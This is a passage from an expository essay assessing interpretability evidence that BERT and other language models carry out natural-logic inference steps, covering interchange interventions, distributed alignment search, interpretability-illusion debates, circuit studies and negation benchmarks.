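Many swaps in MQNLI are easy to pass because most neutral pairs stay neutral however their object noun phrases are related, so the 38.3% figure is not the share of inferences in which BERT uses the relation. When Geiger and colleagues generated the data, they made the four possible relations between noun phrases equally common, and 98% of the pairs were neutral before they balanced the labels. At most 4 × 2% = 8% of sentence frames could therefore have had a non-neutral label with at least one of the four relations.

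If the 1,000 sampled examples had the dataset's balance of labels, about 333 were neutral, and roughly 300 of those would stay neutral after any swap of this relation. BERT would pass every swap into these examples just by continuing to answer neutral, so these examples could make up most of the 383.

However, they could not form a valid clique on their own, because no swap into them is impactful. The clique also needs at least one example whose label should change, and BERT must respond correctly when that example receives the vector from any other member. Since the sample had about 333 neutral examples, at least about 50 of the 383 must have had other labels. So the result is good evidence that BERT uses information about the object noun phrases at this location, but poor evidence of how often it does so.

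It is also hard to tell from the clique sizes exactly what information the vector carries. Geiger and colleagues tried 22 rival algorithms in which the intermediate result depended on one extra word or left out one or two of the four words in the object noun phrases. All 22 had smaller cliques, which Geiger and colleagues see as further support for their hypothesis. But the best rival, which also used the premise's subject noun, reached 37.2%, only 11 examples fewer than their own algorithm, and ten of the 22 scored above 30%. A large group of neutral examples that pass under many hypotheses would explain why so many rivals did this well.

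The experiment also did not test the shape of the tree. Each reduced algorithm has one intermediate result, so a successful swap shows that the result affects the final label, but not that it does so through the next phrase up. In the full algorithm, the relation between "odd idea" and "idea" helps determine the relation between the verb phrases, which then helps determine the label. Testing this would require swaps at several nodes together. The paper's abstract says that BERT's representations encode the compositional structure of MQNLI, which is more than the separate tests establish.

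### The training taught the intermediate results

BERT's training included direct examples of these relations as well as labeled sentence pairs. For each sentence pair, Geiger and colleagues added 11 smaller examples, such as "odd idea" and "idea" with the label *forward*. These covered all the nodes except the comparisons of quantifiers and negation. BERT had therefore learned to predict the relation between object noun phrases, which was the most successful node in the swaps.

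They added these examples because the test would otherwise be unfair by the 2019 standard. BERT's test score fell from 88.50% to 54.51% without the smaller examples. This is a good reason to include them when testing whether BERT can learn the task, but it doesn't answer the objection that the training supplied the structure. The paper does not discuss that objection directly.

In the smaller training examples, the phrases appeared at their usual positions with the rest of the sentence masked, and BERT predicted their relation from the CLS vector at the top layer. This training did not require BERT to compute the same relation at layer 4 when it processed a whole sentence, or to use it for the sentence's label. BERT learned the relation as a separate task and, on some examples, apparently reused it as a step in a longer inference. The swaps support this claim, but not the stronger one that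 the structure emerged by itself.

The uneven results suggest that teaching BERT a relation is not enough to make it use the relation this way. The training covered subject and object noun phrases in the same way, but the largest clique for object phrases was nearly six times as large as the largest for subject phrases. The three comparisons without labels averaged 13.9%, slightly more than the 12.3% average for the ten with labels. This is not strong evidence of emergence, though, because there are only a few possible pairs of quantifiers or negations, and each has its own signature. A vector that only recorded the two words would pass the same swaps.

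The BiLSTM also trained on the smaller examples, but its cliques never exceeded 2.5%, so the labels don't produce modules in every network. However, the comparison with BERT is confounded. The BiLSTM had no pretraining, and its phrases appeared at the left of the input instead of at their usual positions in the sentence, which may have made it harder to reuse what it learned about them. It also failed the task, so there was little reason to expect it to follow the algorithm.

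A better test of emergence would be whether a network can pass the hardest split without labels for the smaller phrases. Neither BERT nor any of the networks in the 2019 study did so. The evidence from MoNLI is more relevant to whether the steps form by themselves, because BERT's NLI training there used only sentence labels, with none for the relation between two nouns. However, the largest consistent subset in MoNLI was only 3.7% of the examples.

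## Does the network represent a relation between words, or only the two words?

The searches for natural logic inside BERT in 2020 and 2021 worked by swapping a whole vector of 768 numbers at a time. This can fail even if BERT has the right module, because a vector that carries the lexical relation may also carry information about "not", and the swap replaces both. Swapping a smaller group of numbers doesn't help if the relation is spread over many neurons that also have other functions.

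In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed a method for such cases and used it to find a perfect match between BERT and INFER on MoNLI. When they then split the state that seemed to carry the lexical relation into smaller parts, those parts appeared to carry the two words.

### Two neurons that share two inputs

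Their first example is a tiny network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has two neurons:

H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q  
H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q  
output = H1 + H2 − 1.8

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The answer is "true" if the output is above zero, which happens only when p and q are both 1.

Suppose we guess that H1 stands for p and H2 for q. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source and copy p from the source. The algorithm now has p = 1 and q = 1, so it answers "true". The network's values are:

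| State | H1 | H2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| Base with H1 copied from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 |
| Base with p copied in the rotated basis | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

Copying H1 gives −0.26, which means "false". Changing p from 0 to 1 should add 0.94 to H1 and 0.34 to H2, but copying H1 leaves H2 unchanged. Copying both neurons would work here, but only because the base and source have the same q. If the source were (1, 0), copying both would also carry over q = 0 and give −0.52, although the algorithm still predicts "true".

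If we rotate the point (H1, H2) back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are exactly p and q. We then copy the first coordinate from the source and rotate forward again. This gives the correct output, 0.08, and the same procedure works for every base and source.

The wrong guess that H1 is p is hard to detect, because copying H1 gives the predicted answer for 15 of the 16 combinations of base and source. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore 94%.

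### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows in advance which rotation, if any, would isolate the lexical relation in BERT. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns it from examples:

1. Choose an algorithm, a location in the network, and a number of dimensions k for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both vectors at that location with the same matrix R.
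3. Replace k coordinates of the base's rotated vector with the source's, rotate the result back, and let the network finish its computation.
4. Compare the network's output with the label that the algorithm gives after the matching swap. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the algorithm's label more probable, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
5. After repeating this for many pairs, measure the IIA.

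The swap in step 3 amounts to:

h<sub>new</sub> = h<sub>base</sub> + R<sup>T</sup>PR(h<sub>source</sub> − h<sub>base</sub>)

Here P keeps the k chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. The formula takes the difference between the two vectors and adds to the base only the part that lies in the chosen subspace. An algorithm with two variables needs two separate subspaces, and each can take its values from a different source.

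Learning R took 1,105 seconds for BERT, whereas Geiger and colleagues estimate that trying every group of 32 neurons out of 768 would take about 10⁵⁸ seconds. But researchers still have to choose the location and k, and the number of parameters in R grows with the square of the vector's length. Rotating the vectors of all BERT's tokens together would require about 15.4 billion parameters, so the study used only the CLS column.

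A later version of DAS got the best results on *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark of methods for separating the roles of a language model's internal states.

### A perfect match on MoNLI

The network was the smaller standard BERT, already trained on MNLI. Geiger and colleagues trained it further on a random sample of MoNLI examples until it got every label right, including those in a held-out test set. They then applied DAS at layers 7, 9 and 11, with 64, 128 or 256 dimensions for each variable.

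They compared three algorithms, all of which solve the task. One has separate variables for the lexical relation and for "not", as INFER does. Another has a variable for the relation only. The third stores one of the two nouns and leaves everything else to the final step. The table shows the range of IIA over the three subspace sizes, in per cent:

| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
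|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical relation and "not" | 65–67 | 96–100 | 86–92 |
| Lexical relation | 88–91 | 100 | 97–100 |
| One noun | 88–89 | 93–96 | 88–93 |

With 256 dimensions for the relation and another 256 for "not", every swap at layer 9 gave the label that INFER predicts. The 2020 swaps replaced only the relation. These swaps also replaced "not", alone or together with a relation from a different source. So at layer 9 BERT keeps its information about the nouns separate from its information about "not", and hasn't yet combined them into a label. This is stronger evidence of separation than the probing studies, because the swaps show that later layers use both kinds of information.

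The swaps changed only the CLS vector and left the base's own nouns and "not" in their usual columns. The labels still followed the swaps, so the last three layers must rely almost entirely on the CLS vector.

The scores come from the best of three runs and from the same swaps that DAS used to learn the rotation, so they're somewhat inflated. An appendix also reports results on unseen swaps over the course of training.

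Geiger and colleagues compared DAS with two methods that swap ordinary neurons. One replaced each learned direction with the closest single neuron and scored between 47% and 51%, about chance. The other tried groups of adjacent neurons from only five starting points in the vector and reportedly scored between 50% and 64%. But its nine scores exactly match the nine the paper reports for a different network on a different task, so one set is probably a copying error.

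### Splitting the relation into two nouns

A score of 100% doesn't show that BERT has computed the lexical relation by layer 9. Like the 2020 swaps, these swaps would also succeed if the state held only the two nouns and later layers computed their relation.

As an extreme example, we can replace both nouns in the input text of the base sentences with the source's nouns. Any network that labels every pair correctly will then give the label that INFER predicts, so by this measure the text "represents" the lexical relation perfectly before the network has computed anything.

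Geiger and colleagues tested whether the relation's subspace represents the relation or only the two nouns. They kept the first rotation fixed and learned a second one inside that subspace. They assigned half of the subspace to one of the nouns and copied only that half from the source. If this has the same effect as changing that noun in the text, the subspace represents the noun.

For example, suppose the base pair is "A pug runs" and "A dog runs", and the source pair's nouns are "animal" and "organism". Neither pair contains "not", and both relations are forward. If the subspace carried only the value *forward*, copying some or all of it would leave the label as entailment. If half of it carries the premise's noun, copying that half should make BERT compare "animal" with "dog", which is a reverse relation, so the label should become neutral. BERT can't have stored this relation before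 the copy, because "animal" and "dog" come from different inputs, so later layers have to compute it.

The half-sized subspaces scored 97% or 98% at layer 9. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the apparent representation of lexical entailment is a "data structure" holding the identities of two words. The earlier score of 100% helps to show that the subspace holds both nouns. If it held only the premise's noun, copying all of it would pair the source's premise noun with the base's hypothesis noun, and BERT would often give the wrong label.

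The test may not have used sources as informative as the one in this example. According to an appendix, the researchers chose a new noun broader or narrower than the one in the base's premise, so that the new pair would have a clear relation. They apparently built the source sentences from that same pair. Suppose the base goes from "dog" to "animal" and the new noun is "pug". The source would go from "dog" to "pug", a reverse relation, and putting "pug" into the base's hypothesis would produce the same relation. A subspace that carried only the relation *reverse* would then pass the test too.

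The scores are some evidence against this worry. If copying a noun and copying the relation always led to the same predicted label, DAS should have done equally well with both at layer 9, but it reached 100% for the relation and only 93% to 96% for the noun. The main text describes swapping the premise's noun, but the appendix describes swapping the hypothesis's. Repeating the test with only sources that separate the two explanations would settle the question.

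Even if the subspace carries information about individual nouns, it may not carry their full identities. Every pair in MoNLI consists of a broader and a narrower noun, so it could be enough to know how general each one is. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) reports that models trained to recognise such pairs take a similar shortcut, learning which words tend to be the broader term, such as "device" and "appliance", instead of how two words relate. In *HyperLex* (2016), people gave "plant" a score of 0.13 as a type of "animal", while two trained models gave it 6.95 and 7.39, apparently because "animal" is so often the broader term. The swaps in BERT can't show whether the subspace carries a noun's identity or only its generality, because they only reveal which of two labels BERT chooses.

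### A relation that does not split

Geiger and colleagues ran the same tests on a *hierarchical equality* task, which psychologists have used to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is:

(w = x) = (y = z)

The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For example, it is true for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but false for A, B, C, C. The natural algorithm first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

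They trained a small network with three hidden layers on this task, using random vectors as objects. It got every answer right on vectors it had never seen. At the first layer, DAS found subspaces for the two equality relations with an IIA of up to 100%. The best IIA fell to 67% at the second layer and 53% at the third, presumably because the network had combined the two results by then.

When the researchers tried to split the relation by assigning half of the subspace for "w = x" to the first object, the IIA was only 50% or 51%. They conclude that the network represents an abstract equality relation rather than the two objects.

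A network that they built by hand for the same task shows how this can happen. Each object is a single number, and two neurons compare the first pair:

first neuron = the larger of 0 and w − x  
second neuron = the larger of 0 and x − w

Both neurons are 0 if w and x are both 0.23 or both 0.91. A later layer can tell from these two neurons that the objects match, but it can't recover the original numbers. If w is 0.91 and x is 0.23, the neurons are 0.68 and 0, which shows that the objects differ.

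In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern with rotations. Even with more flexible transformations, the score for the first object's identity stayed near 50%. Yet further experiments suggested that its identity was present in the hidden states, and they attributed the failure to find it to the limited capacity of their transformation. A score of 50% therefore shows only that the researchers found no rotation that lets them swap one object separately, and the network may still represent the objects.

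The two tasks still give an informative contrast, since DAS found a subspace for the relation in both but could split it in only one. However, the networks were trained very differently. The equality network was continually given new objects, so it had to learn a rule that works for all of them. BERT was trained on a limited set of nouns and had to learn something about each one, because no general rule determines that a pug is a dog. If its training and test examples shared nouns, as is likely with a random sample, it could even have memorised many of the pairs.

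### Could BERT compare the nouns after layer 9?

BERT may bring the two nouns together by layer 9 and work out their relation afterwards. Its final label depends on both nouns, so the last three layers must combine them somehow. Geiger and colleagues can't rule this out, because they tested the split only at layer 9. At layer 11, they again used DAS to find subspaces for the lexical relation, with scores between 97% and 100%, but they don't report trying to split these subspaces.

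In the vision transformers studied in *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), earlier layers represent individual objects and later layers compute whether two objects are the same. These transformers process images with the same kind of architecture as BERT. In a task much like hierarchical equality, changing the intermediate state for one pair from "same" to "different" made a network behave as if that pair differed. BERT might do something similar with nouns in layers 10 and 11.

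But BERT could also get the right labels without computing the relation from the premise's noun to the hypothesis's. The alternative to INFER exchanges the two nouns under "not" before comparing them. Swaps of the relation were supposed to rule this out, but they can't if they actually copy the two nouns. Under the alternative, BERT would exchange the copied nouns after layer 9, compare them, and give the same label as INFER every time.

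To show that BERT computes the relation, researchers would need to find a state after layer 9 that passes the swap tests for the relation and no longer splits into separate parts for the two nouns. The swaps would again have to mix plain and negated pairs, to rule out a state that carries only the final label.

### What this does to the 2020 claim

In 2020, Geiger and colleagues took successful swaps as evidence that one of BERT's vectors, above the hypothesis's noun at layer 3, stores the lexical relation. The later experiment shows that successful swaps don't establish this. The vector could have stored only the two nouns, since the lower layers can bring in information from the premise.

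The 2023 study doesn't show that this happened here, because it used a BERT with different training and examined another column and much later layers. Nobody tried to split the layer 3 vector into two nouns, so it may still have represented a relation between them, rather than only the two nouns, for the small groups of examples on which the swaps worked.

Swapping whole vectors may also have made those groups small, whereas DAS leaves most of the vector unchanged. But clique size and IIA measure different things, and the two networks differ, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement comes from the method.

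The 2023 study establishes that BERT gathers information about the nouns and about "not" in one vector, keeps the two apart, and uses both to choose a label. But this separation comes before the step in INFER that finds the lexical relation. If the last three layers of BERT only looked up each combination of two nouns and the presence or absence of "not" in a stored list of answers, and the list were long enough, all the swaps at layer 9 would still succeed.

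## When does a successful intervention fail to show a module?

In the 2023 MoNLI experiment, the researchers at first misidentified the information that their swaps copied, but BERT did use that information. Other researchers have since described interventions that produce the predicted output even though the network does not normally use the part they change, or has not learned the task at all. Most of these cases come from tasks other than NLI, so we should ask whether each could also have happened in BERT.

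### Activating a pathway that is normally inactive

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe a tiny network that outputs whatever number x it receives. It has three hidden units:

h1 = x  
h2 = 0  
h3 = x  
output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

Only h3 carries the input to the output. h1 also holds a copy of x, but its weight in the output is zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it *causally disconnected*. They call h2 *dormant* because h2 is zero for every input, even though its weight in the output is large.

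Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying h1 or h2 from the source leaves the output at 1. But DAS can also copy a direction that lies between two units, such as the diagonal halfway between h1 and h2:

| State | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source (5) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with h3 copied from the source | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with the diagonal copied from the source | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

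The source and base differ by 4 in h1 and are equal in h2. Copying the diagonal splits that difference between the two units, adding 2 to each. This gives h2 a value that no input produces, and the output changes to 5. The same happens for every base and source, so the diagonal gets a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), although the network normally passes nothing through h2.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that some of GPT-2's attention heads, which move information between words, signal whether the repeated name came first or second. It had also found that the MLP in layer 8, which processes each word's vector separately, contributes little to the task.

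They used DAS to look for a single direction that carries this signal, both inside that MLP and in the *residual stream*, the running vector to which every part of the network adds its output. The MLP compresses the 3,072 numbers in its internal state to 768 before adding them to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of that internal state are causally disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the MLP's output.

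Each swap used a source sentence with the two names in the opposite order, so the swap should have made GPT-2 choose the wrong name. The table shows the percentage by which the swaps reduced GPT-2's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, and the percentage of cases in which they changed its answer. A reduction above 100% means GPT-2 preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they copied | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
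|---|---|---|
| MLP: direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP: the same without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| MLP: whole state | −8 | 0.0 |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream: the same without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6 | 54.8 |

In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. Every part of that vector is connected to something above it, so "disconnected" here means only that three attention heads known to matter for the task cannot read it. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and copying the whole state has the opposite effect. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so such a direction needn't reflect anything the MLP has learned. They expect to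 find one in any MLP between two parts of a network that communicate through the residual stream.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a network's states usually vary with the input partly in directions that the next step ignores, so even a genuine representation can have a disconnected part. Geiger also co-wrote the later conference version of the Makelov paper.

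They use the tiny network to show that removing this part would also discredit h3, which does carry the input. The direction of h3, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and an effective part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, they calculate that copying only the effective part changes the output to 1.8 instead of 5.

This result depends on using the effective part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define swaps for directions of length one. Rescaling the effective part to that length gives an output of 5, so h3 passes their test. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but rescaling removes it.

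However, the diagonal also passes the rescaled test. The network's output is a single number, so only one direction affects it, and the effective parts of h3 and the diagonal both lie along that direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the genuine case from the illusory one in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the axes can give the diagonal the role of h3. In GPT-2, they say, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's state with the residual stream, which are different components of the network.

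The two groups also disagree about whether DAS found anything in GPT-2's MLP. Wu and colleagues say that an IIA of 4% means DAS failed to find relevant structure, since GPT-2 gets more than 90% of the sentences right. They also point out that the measure based on preferences can be large even when the probabilities barely change. For example, if the probability of the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, the measure would count that as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that several parts of a network often contribute to the same signal, so three parts with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

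The two papers agree much more on the measurements than on how to interpret them. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, DAS gave an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. A score as low as 4% gives little reason to believe in a module under either interpretation.

The objection in this form doesn't apply to the NLI searches of 2020 and 2021, because they copied whole vectors. Each copied vector had occurred in a real run, so the combination of values within it was not new, though the swap did combine it with unchanged vectors from the base. The DAS study of MoNLI copied subspaces, so it could in principle have activated a dormant direction. But it searched the vectors that BERT passes from layer to layer, where Makelov and colleagues recommend looking, and its best scores were close to 100%.

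Comparing the subspace with the whole vector would still be a useful check. In MoNLI, copying the whole CLS vector normally changes the information about both "not" and the nouns. If both pairs contain "not", or neither does, swapping the subspace should give the same label as swapping the whole vector.

### An alignment that fits any algorithm

DAS can only rotate a vector before copying part of it. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and an alignment could use any reversible function of the network's state. Sutter and colleagues prove that without some restriction, a perfect match is almost guaranteed. Their theorem says that any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under these conditions:

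- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as sentences do.
- Different inputs always produce different states at every layer.
- Every layer has possible states that lead to each output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables.

MoNLI can illustrate why such a match is possible. Suppose we name each of BERT's states by the lexical relation and a serial number for the sentence pair. If pair 17 has a forward relation, its state is called (forward, 17). No real input produces a state named (reverse, 17), but copying a reverse relation into pair 17 produces that name. We can therefore give the name to any unused state, so we choose one that makes BERT output the label that INFER predicts. If we do this for every pair, every intervention succeeds.

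The naming scheme now contains the answers, so it doesn't matter how BERT itself works them out. The same trick would work for the alternative to INFER that exchanges the two nouns under "not". A perfect score would therefore no longer help distinguish the two algorithms.

Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such an alignment from examples. They therefore trained flexible alignments, using reversible neural networks in place of rotations. On the hierarchical equality task, these alignments scored almost perfectly at every layer, including the third, where rotations do badly. They also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

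They also aligned an algorithm for completing sentences with the right name to Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Of the four model sizes they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task, but the flexible alignments reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of all four sizes. For the largest model, an alignment with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only begins to solve the task after about 3,000 steps.

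Rotations followed the largest model's real performance more closely, which seems to favour them, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify this intuition. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own task accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can supply part of the solution.

Another possible restriction is to require that alignments generalise to unseen sentences. When the training and test sentences had different names, the flexible alignment had low IIA. The serial-number scheme for MoNLI would also fail, because it assigns no serial number to a sentence pair it has not seen. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear alignments when there is reason to believe a network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they say, researchers have to weigh an alignment's accuracy against its complexity. This revives the earlier debate about probes, and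 some researchers have already adapted control tasks to interventions.

The theorem casts little doubt on the searches of 2020 and 2021, which copied vectors unchanged and had no alignment to train. It casts more doubt on the MoNLI results from DAS. DAS uses only rotations, but choosing a subspace of 256 dimensions in BERT's 768 still leaves 256 × 512 = 131,072 numbers free to vary, while MoNLI has only 2,678 examples. Those examples allow millions of swaps, but all of them reuse the same 2,678 vectors. A rotation could therefore fit particular nouns without capturing anything that applies to others.

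### Several subnetworks for one behaviour

Even an alignment that generalises might describe only one of several mechanisms in a network. Recent studies of *circuits* have examined this possibility. A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly carries out one behaviour, and researchers usually test it by disabling the rest of the network. Unlike a module in the sense of an intermediate result, a circuit can include all the steps from input to output.

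Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete a sentence with the right name. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The first circuit has 1,158 connections and the second has 1,289, each about 4% of the total. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit got every sentence right. The two circuits share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 in either circuit.

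Chen and colleagues say this overlap is close to chance. GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections, so two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. The real overlap is roughly double that. They also report 20 good circuits whose common part shrank as they found more, and another circuit with only three connections, none of which was indispensable.

They conclude that several circuits support the task during normal operation, but one of their own results makes this doubtful. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though the remaining network contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are crucial, or the roughly 30,000 connections outside both circuits interfere with the second circuit. The second circuit can do the task by itself, but this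 doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses it as an independent route.

Different circuits may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues used a copying task in which the input contains a sequence such as A B C D, then later repeats A B C, and the model has to predict D. They varied only how common the words were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but circuits found for one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also indicated that the models' internal states for rare and common words were interchangeable.

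The tests' ability to detect different mechanisms was checked on small transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The tests found differences in both structure and function in six models that demonstrably used different components for the two rules. For the frequency ranges, the tests could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

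A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. They scored circuits for Llama-3.1-8B on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the model with the circuit disabled. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.60 on the boxes but only 0.12 on addition. A circuit extracted from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, so one could not tell from its scores that it combined two mechanisms.

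Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as asking about the first box or the eighth. They tested 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. One model's circuit for the first box scored 0.93 on questions about that box but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. They recommend grouping examples by the connections that matter most for each example before looking for a circuit.

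A circuit can also matter to a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five language models. For circuits made of attention heads and MLPs, a median of 88.6% of the parts important for one example were also important for at least half of the task's examples. But disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but a median of only 3.9% of the neurons important for one example were also important for at least half of the task's examples.

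The extraction method affected which circuit was found more than the task did. When Li and Subramani used two extraction methods on the same task, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used a single method on different tasks, the average overlap was 0.56.

How much two circuits appear to overlap can also depend on how researchers compare them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) studied transformers trained to choose the next step of short logical proofs. The ten most important attention heads in two networks overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random.

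There was also evidence that some components serve specifically to combine steps. Circuits for proofs with several rules contained components that were missing from the circuits for single rules. In one group of sparse networks, disabling these components made the combined proofs less accurate but mostly preserved accuracy on single rules.

For NLI, these results are evidence against the view that BERT stores a relation in only one location. They are weaker evidence against the claim that a particular state carries information BERT uses. Interchange interventions also partly avoid the specificity problem, because they have to produce a particular label, which merely damaging the network won't do reliably in both directions.

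Mixed circuits are more worrying, because BERT might handle nouns for dogs and nouns for food differently, and an average IIA over all of MoNLI would hide this. The 2020 search for cliques is better suited to finding groups of nouns that BERT handles differently, and such differences would explain why its largest clique covered so few kinds of noun.

### Which checks did the NLI studies run?

The most basic check is to test a trained alignment on new words. Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and found that DAS overfits when it trains on few names. Wu and colleagues also insist on separate test examples. They criticise another experiment by Makelov and colleagues for learning a direction from one pair of facts, because any direction that makes the model return the source's answer would pass.

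The 2020 and 2021 searches had no alignment to test in this way. The DAS study did, but even its unseen swaps probably involved familiar nouns. A stricter test would be to learn the rotation from pairs about people, food and instruments, then swap states between pairs about dogs and buildings.

An untrained network provides a baseline for how much of a score comes from the alignment itself. Sutter and colleagues cite the DAS study as among the studies in which random networks sometimes scored above chance. On MoNLI, an untrained BERT would be particularly useful because its vectors would still carry information about the input words. The 2020 search used coin flips for comparison instead, and the 2021 search used a BiLSTM that had failed to learn the task.

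Testing rival algorithms can show whether a successful match supports one explanation over the others. The 2020 study tested only INFER, while the 2021 study and the DAS study each compared several algorithms. Neither study that used MoNLI tested the algorithm that swaps the nouns under "not".

Circuit research also suggests testing whether what works for one group of examples works for another. With MoNLI, researchers could learn a separate rotation for each family of nouns and test it on the other families. If the rotations transferred, that would be good evidence of a shared code, even if they looked different.

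A positive control would make failures easier to interpret, as in the copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues. The CompTree networks could serve as the control because they have MQNLI's tree of phrases built in. If the clique search found only small cliques in those networks too, small cliques in BERT would be weak evidence that BERT lacks the same steps.

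## Do large language models separate the steps of an inference?

Most of these experiments used networks trained for NLI on labelled pairs, with a small classifier on top to choose the label. A generative language model instead receives the premise and hypothesis in a prompt and outputs its answer as text. It was also trained on far more text than BERT, so it may identify a hypothesis as true without using the premise.

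### Two negations and a horse

A model can solve MoNLI by reversing the word relation whenever "not" appears, but not the ScoNe benchmark by Jingyuan She and colleagues. ScoNe expands each of MoNLI's 1,202 negated pairs into a set of six, with up to two negations that may or may not apply to the noun. The table gives one set, slightly shortened. The hypothesis is always the premise with "racehorse" in place of "horse".

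| Premise | Negations that apply to "horse" | Correct label | Label if "not" always reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cowboy fell off a horse | no negation | neutral | neutral |
| The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | 0 of 1 | neutral | entailment |
| The cowboy, not very old, was not proud that he fell off a horse | 0 of 2 | neutral | entailment |
| There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | 2 of 2 | neutral | entailment |
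| The cowboy did not fall off a horse | 1 of 1 | entailment | entailment |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not important | 1 of 2 | entailment | entailment |

In the third sentence, the cowboy fell off the horse whether or not he was proud, so neither negation affects the inference. In the fourth, the two negations cancel. A system that always reverses the relation gets three of the six right. One that ignores negation gets four right, as does one that reverses the relation only when the sentence contains exactly one negation. To get all six, a system has to determine which negations apply to the noun and whether they cancel.

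These are some of the scores from 2023, in per cent. DeBERTa had already been trained on three large NLI datasets. InstructGPT refers to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model.

| Negations that apply | DeBERTa | DeBERTa + MoNLI | InstructGPT, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| no negation | 82.0 | 96.2 | 99 |
| 0 of 1 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 97 |
| 0 of 2 | 81.5 | 99.5 | 98 |
| 2 of 2 | 91.0 | 8.9 | 89 |
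| 1 of 1 | 5.0 | 100.0 | 69 |
| 1 of 2 | 5.0 | 100.0 | 43 |

After training on MoNLI, DeBERTa mostly kept the relation unchanged when "not" applied to another part of the sentence, although MoNLI has no examples of that kind. After further training on ScoNe's examples, it also treated two negations as cancelling out and scored 100% in all six conditions.

InstructGPT had no such training. She and colleagues tried six prompts, each with and without worked examples, and the best one asked the model to write out its reasoning first. Its average of 82% looks respectable, but its weakest scores are in exactly the two conditions that a system ignoring negation would fail. (The paper's text gives 48% for the last condition, but 43% fits the average better.)

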